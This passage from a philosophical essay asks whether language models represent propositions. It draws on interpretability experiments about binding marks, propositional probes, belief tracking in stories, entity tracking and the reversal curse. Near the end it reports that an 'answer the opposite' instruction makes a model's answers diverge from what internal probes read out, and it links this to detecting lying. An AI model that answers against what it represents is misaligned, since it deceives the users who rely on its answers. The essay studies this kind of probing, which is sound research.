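To test this, they estimated the difference between the two marks by averaging over 500 texts, which cancelled out the codes for particular people and countries. They then added the difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which should exchange the marks without changing the countries. In LLaMA-30b, a model from Meta, accuracy on the original pairs fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for questions about the second. Guessing would have given about 0.5, so the model was giving each person the other's city. Exchanging the people's marks instead had nearly the same effect. When the experimenters exchanged both sets of marks, Alice matched France again, and accuracy returned to at least 0.97. Random vectors of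 the same size made almost no difference.

The marks are not specific to the relation of living somewhere. In texts with three people, marks from the capitals task gave an accuracy of 0.88 on that task, and marks from a task about coloured shapes still gave 0.71, compared with 0.33 for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task on which a model used a different mechanism.

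In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell (the computer scientist Stuart Russell) and Steinhardt (2024) used such marks to read propositions out of the model Tulu-2-13b. Each text described two people and gave each a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Separate probes found the names, countries, occupations and foods. The method then assigned each country, occupation or food to the person whose mark matched best. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

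On simple texts, the method recovered exactly the right six propositions 97 percent of the time. The figure was 55 percent when the same information appeared in short stories and 26 percent when the stories were in Spanish. A set with even one mistake counted as a failure. Feng and colleagues also divided the number of propositions the method got right by the number in either its answer or the correct one. On this measure it scored 0.99, 0.90 and 0.78 respectively.

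They then repeated the test using a random part of the activations instead of the part that carries the marks. On the simple texts, the separate probes identified the right names, countries, occupations and foods at least 99 percent of the time, but the method almost never combined them into the right six propositions. It scored 0.33 on the more lenient measure, the score it would get by assigning half of the items to the wrong person.

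### Who loves whom?

These experiments show that models keep track of which items belong together, but not that they record which item has which role. Alice can live in France but France can't live in Alice, so a model could work out the roles without recording them. The direction problem doesn't arise here because, in Russell's terms, Alice, France and living in can form only one complex. It does arise for Desdemona and Cassio, because either could love the other and their marks would match in both cases.

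Feng and Steinhardt found that people and countries have different versions of each mark. These versions might represent roles, but in their texts every person has one role and every country has the other, so the versions could equally represent whether an item is a person or a country. We would need texts in which the same names appear in both roles to tell which explanation is right.

The method of Feng and colleagues doesn't read the relation out of the model either. It outputs that Greg *works as* a nurse because "nurse" is on the list of occupations. If a story said that Greg was afraid of apples, the method would presumably output that he likes to eat them, as long as the marks on "Greg" and "apples" matched. The paper leaves for later research the binding of items to roles, which Smolensky's products provide.

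*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also criticizes earlier work for leaving out which relation holds. It describes activations as organized like a grid, with one cell for each pair of an entity and a relation. The model can use a cell to find the other item in the relation. In our example, the cell for Desdemona and loving would lead to Cassio, while the cell for Cassio and loving might lead to Bianca. Such a grid could distinguish Othello's two possible beliefs if it works when both items are people.

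*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with two people. The experimenters gave models stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks, and asked what one character believes a container holds. Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. Exchanging the names gives a different story, as it does with loving. The experimenters used only stories about which Llama-3-70B had answered correctly, so the model must somehow be using the direction of observation.

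They then replaced the activations at the sentences about who can observe whom with activations from a story where the character could see the other. When they did this in layers 10 to 23, which are successive stages of the model's computation, the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. This locates the information that the model uses. But the replacement changed whether the character could see the other, rather than simply swapping the observer and the person observed, so we still don't know how the model distinguishes the two roles.

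### When the parts come together

Another experiment by Prakash and colleagues shows how a model gets from a question to an answer. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains. In a second story, Carla goes first and uses tea. They copied the activation at the last position before the answer from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", although the correct answer was "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second.

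This is because the earlier activation represented something like "the first drink", not yet tea, and the model then retrieved the first drink in the story it was reading. The activation's effect on what the model says therefore depends on the rest of the text.

Models rely on more than the order in which things appear. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and we ask what Tim loves. The experimenters copied in an activation from another text, where the question was about Ann, who came second, and the answer was "pie". If the activation meant "the second item", the model should now say "jam". If it meant "what Ann loves", the model should say "ale", and if it pointed directly to pie, the model should say "pie".

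All three effects appeared. With twenty groups of items, order had the most influence at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20 percent of the answers, and the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. An account combining all three predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95 percent agreement. So there is no single code for binding that works the same way everywhere. The experiment doesn't settle the question about roles, because the lovers in these texts are always people and the things they love are always food or drink.

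Stories in which things change are harder. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that described objects in seven boxes, then described some objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with words such as "Box 1 contains the". At the final word, probes of CodeLlama-13B identified whether an object was in the box in question with an accuracy of nearly 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. But probes for which box each object was in scored less than 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The experimenters concluded that the model gathers the information it needs once it is clear which box the question is about, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of all the boxes.

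The same researchers found that when the model reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it tags the jar in a way that makes it less likely to say "jar", whichever box the question is about. They predicted several kinds of mistake from this and confirmed that the model makes them. The text denies that the jar is in Box 2, but the tag applies to the jar. Wittgenstein's remark that we negate a proposition and not a thing applies here, although Tang and colleagues don't discuss him.

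In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. In Gemma and Llama models, they found a small group of these heads that pass on binding information and use the updated binding when a question comes. The models may still have no complete record of the boxes, but the finding suggests that they do more than look up the original pairs. The two teams studied different tasks, so it is too early to say how general either result is.

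### Facts learned in training

In all these experiments the text supplies the facts. The evidence that models represent whole propositions is weaker for facts learned in training. Chalmers describes how researchers edited a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model would also advise someone who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

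In 2023 researchers described a more general failure of this kind, which they called the reversal curse. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". For example, it may be able to name an actor's mother but not the actor when asked who that woman's son is.

If a model stored the proposition, we would expect it to answer both questions, because "Desdemona loves Cassio" and "Cassio is loved by Desdemona" report the same fact. But people's memories also work better in one direction. Someone who can translate a German word into English may not be able to recall the German word when given the English. The reversal curse therefore doesn't prove that the model fails to represent the fact, but it does show that the stored information is available for fewer purposes than we expect of a belief. It also counts against the model on Herrmann and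 Levinstein's coherence condition.

Models can often answer questions in both directions when the sentence is in their input. The tasks of Gur-Arieh and colleagues include both "Who loves pie?" and "What does Ann love?" But the two questions need different mechanisms, because each position in a text can receive information only from earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, but not the reverse. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model needs a pointer back to Tim. So its success with both questions doesn't show that it uses a single record of the proposition.

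### Is a mark one more item in the list?

Russell made the form of what Othello believes one of the objects of his belief, and the objection was that something would still have to fit the other objects into it. The marks that Feng and Steinhardt found seem open to the same objection. If we write out what the model has, we get

Alice, mark 0, France, mark 0, Bob, mark 1, Thailand, mark 1.

This list has eight entries. Someone who didn't know the system might think a shared mark means the person has never been to the country.

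The marks bind the items because of how the model uses them. When we ask about Alice, it retrieves the country with the matching mark, and this retrieval is not a ninth entry in the list. What Smolensky's products represent also depends on how a system uses them. The sum (1, 3, 2, 1) represents Desdemona as the lover in a system that finds the lover from the first and third numbers. In a system that used the second and fourth numbers instead, it would represent Cassio as the lover. Multiplication gives the two cases different sums, but only the later computation determines which sum represents which case. Russell's account of order in judging included no such rule.

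This comparison with Russell is an inference, since the experimenters are writing about how models retrieve information and not about the unity of the proposition, but their results support it. Exchanging the marks changes the answers, and marks from a task about shapes also work in a task about capitals, so a mark does not stand for a particular relation. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) adds that a model rereads a binding from its source when needed instead of holding it in a fixed slot. In one test, two things each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. A probe at the position of one thing could identify that thing's colours only slightly better than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler.

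A critic may say that retrieval is not enough, since a cloakroom attendant who returns the coat with the matching ticket has not judged that the coat belongs to the customer. This is a good objection to the claim that representing a proposition is only a matter of matching marks. But the model also uses the result to answer a question about where somebody lives, and it would have to use it differently to answer a question about where somebody was born. Theories of content disagree about how much of this use we should require.

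It is also unclear whether we should call the result a whole proposition. Chalmers says that codes for a person and a country can be bound together into a single representation. That seems a little strong, because the two codes stay at different positions until the model combines them to answer a question. If a whole proposition has to be in one place at one time, these experiments provide little evidence that models represent any. But there is good evidence that models represent simple propositions if the model's states and the way it uses them only have to determine who lives where.

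Binding doesn't prevent nonsense, since the arithmetic allows an experimenter to add matching marks to the activations for a table and a penholder. The method of Feng and colleagues never produces the proposition that a nurse lives in an apple, but only because they chose in advance which lists to use and which relation goes with each.

### From representing to believing

A model might represent that Alice lives in France without believing it. If the text began with "Imagine that", the model would still need to keep Alice paired with France to answer questions, and it would probably use the same marks. The marks record the content of the text, so we can't use them to tell believing from supposing. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers agree with it, but they add that this is shorthand and that they aren't claiming models have beliefs as humans do.

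The stories about Bob and Carla raise a different problem, which is that the model has to work out what Bob believes to answer correctly, but doesn't have to believe it itself. An audience can likewise work out that Othello believes Desdemona loves Cassio without sharing his belief. Prakash and colleagues warn that their findings describe computational mechanisms and are not evidence of sentience.

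Feng and colleagues separated what a model represents from how it answers. They put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before their simple texts. This reduced the share of texts for which the model's answers got every fact right from 100 percent to 7 percent. The propositions that the probes read out were still completely right for 98 percent of the texts. They suggest that the model represents the text accurately and then departs from that representation when it answers.

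We would want this kind of evidence if we suspected a model of lying. But an accurate record of a text is not a belief that the text is true. An actor who plays Iago knows what Iago says about Desdemona without believing it. A better test of belief would give the model a text that contradicts what it learned in training, then a task it can complete only by relying on one or the other.
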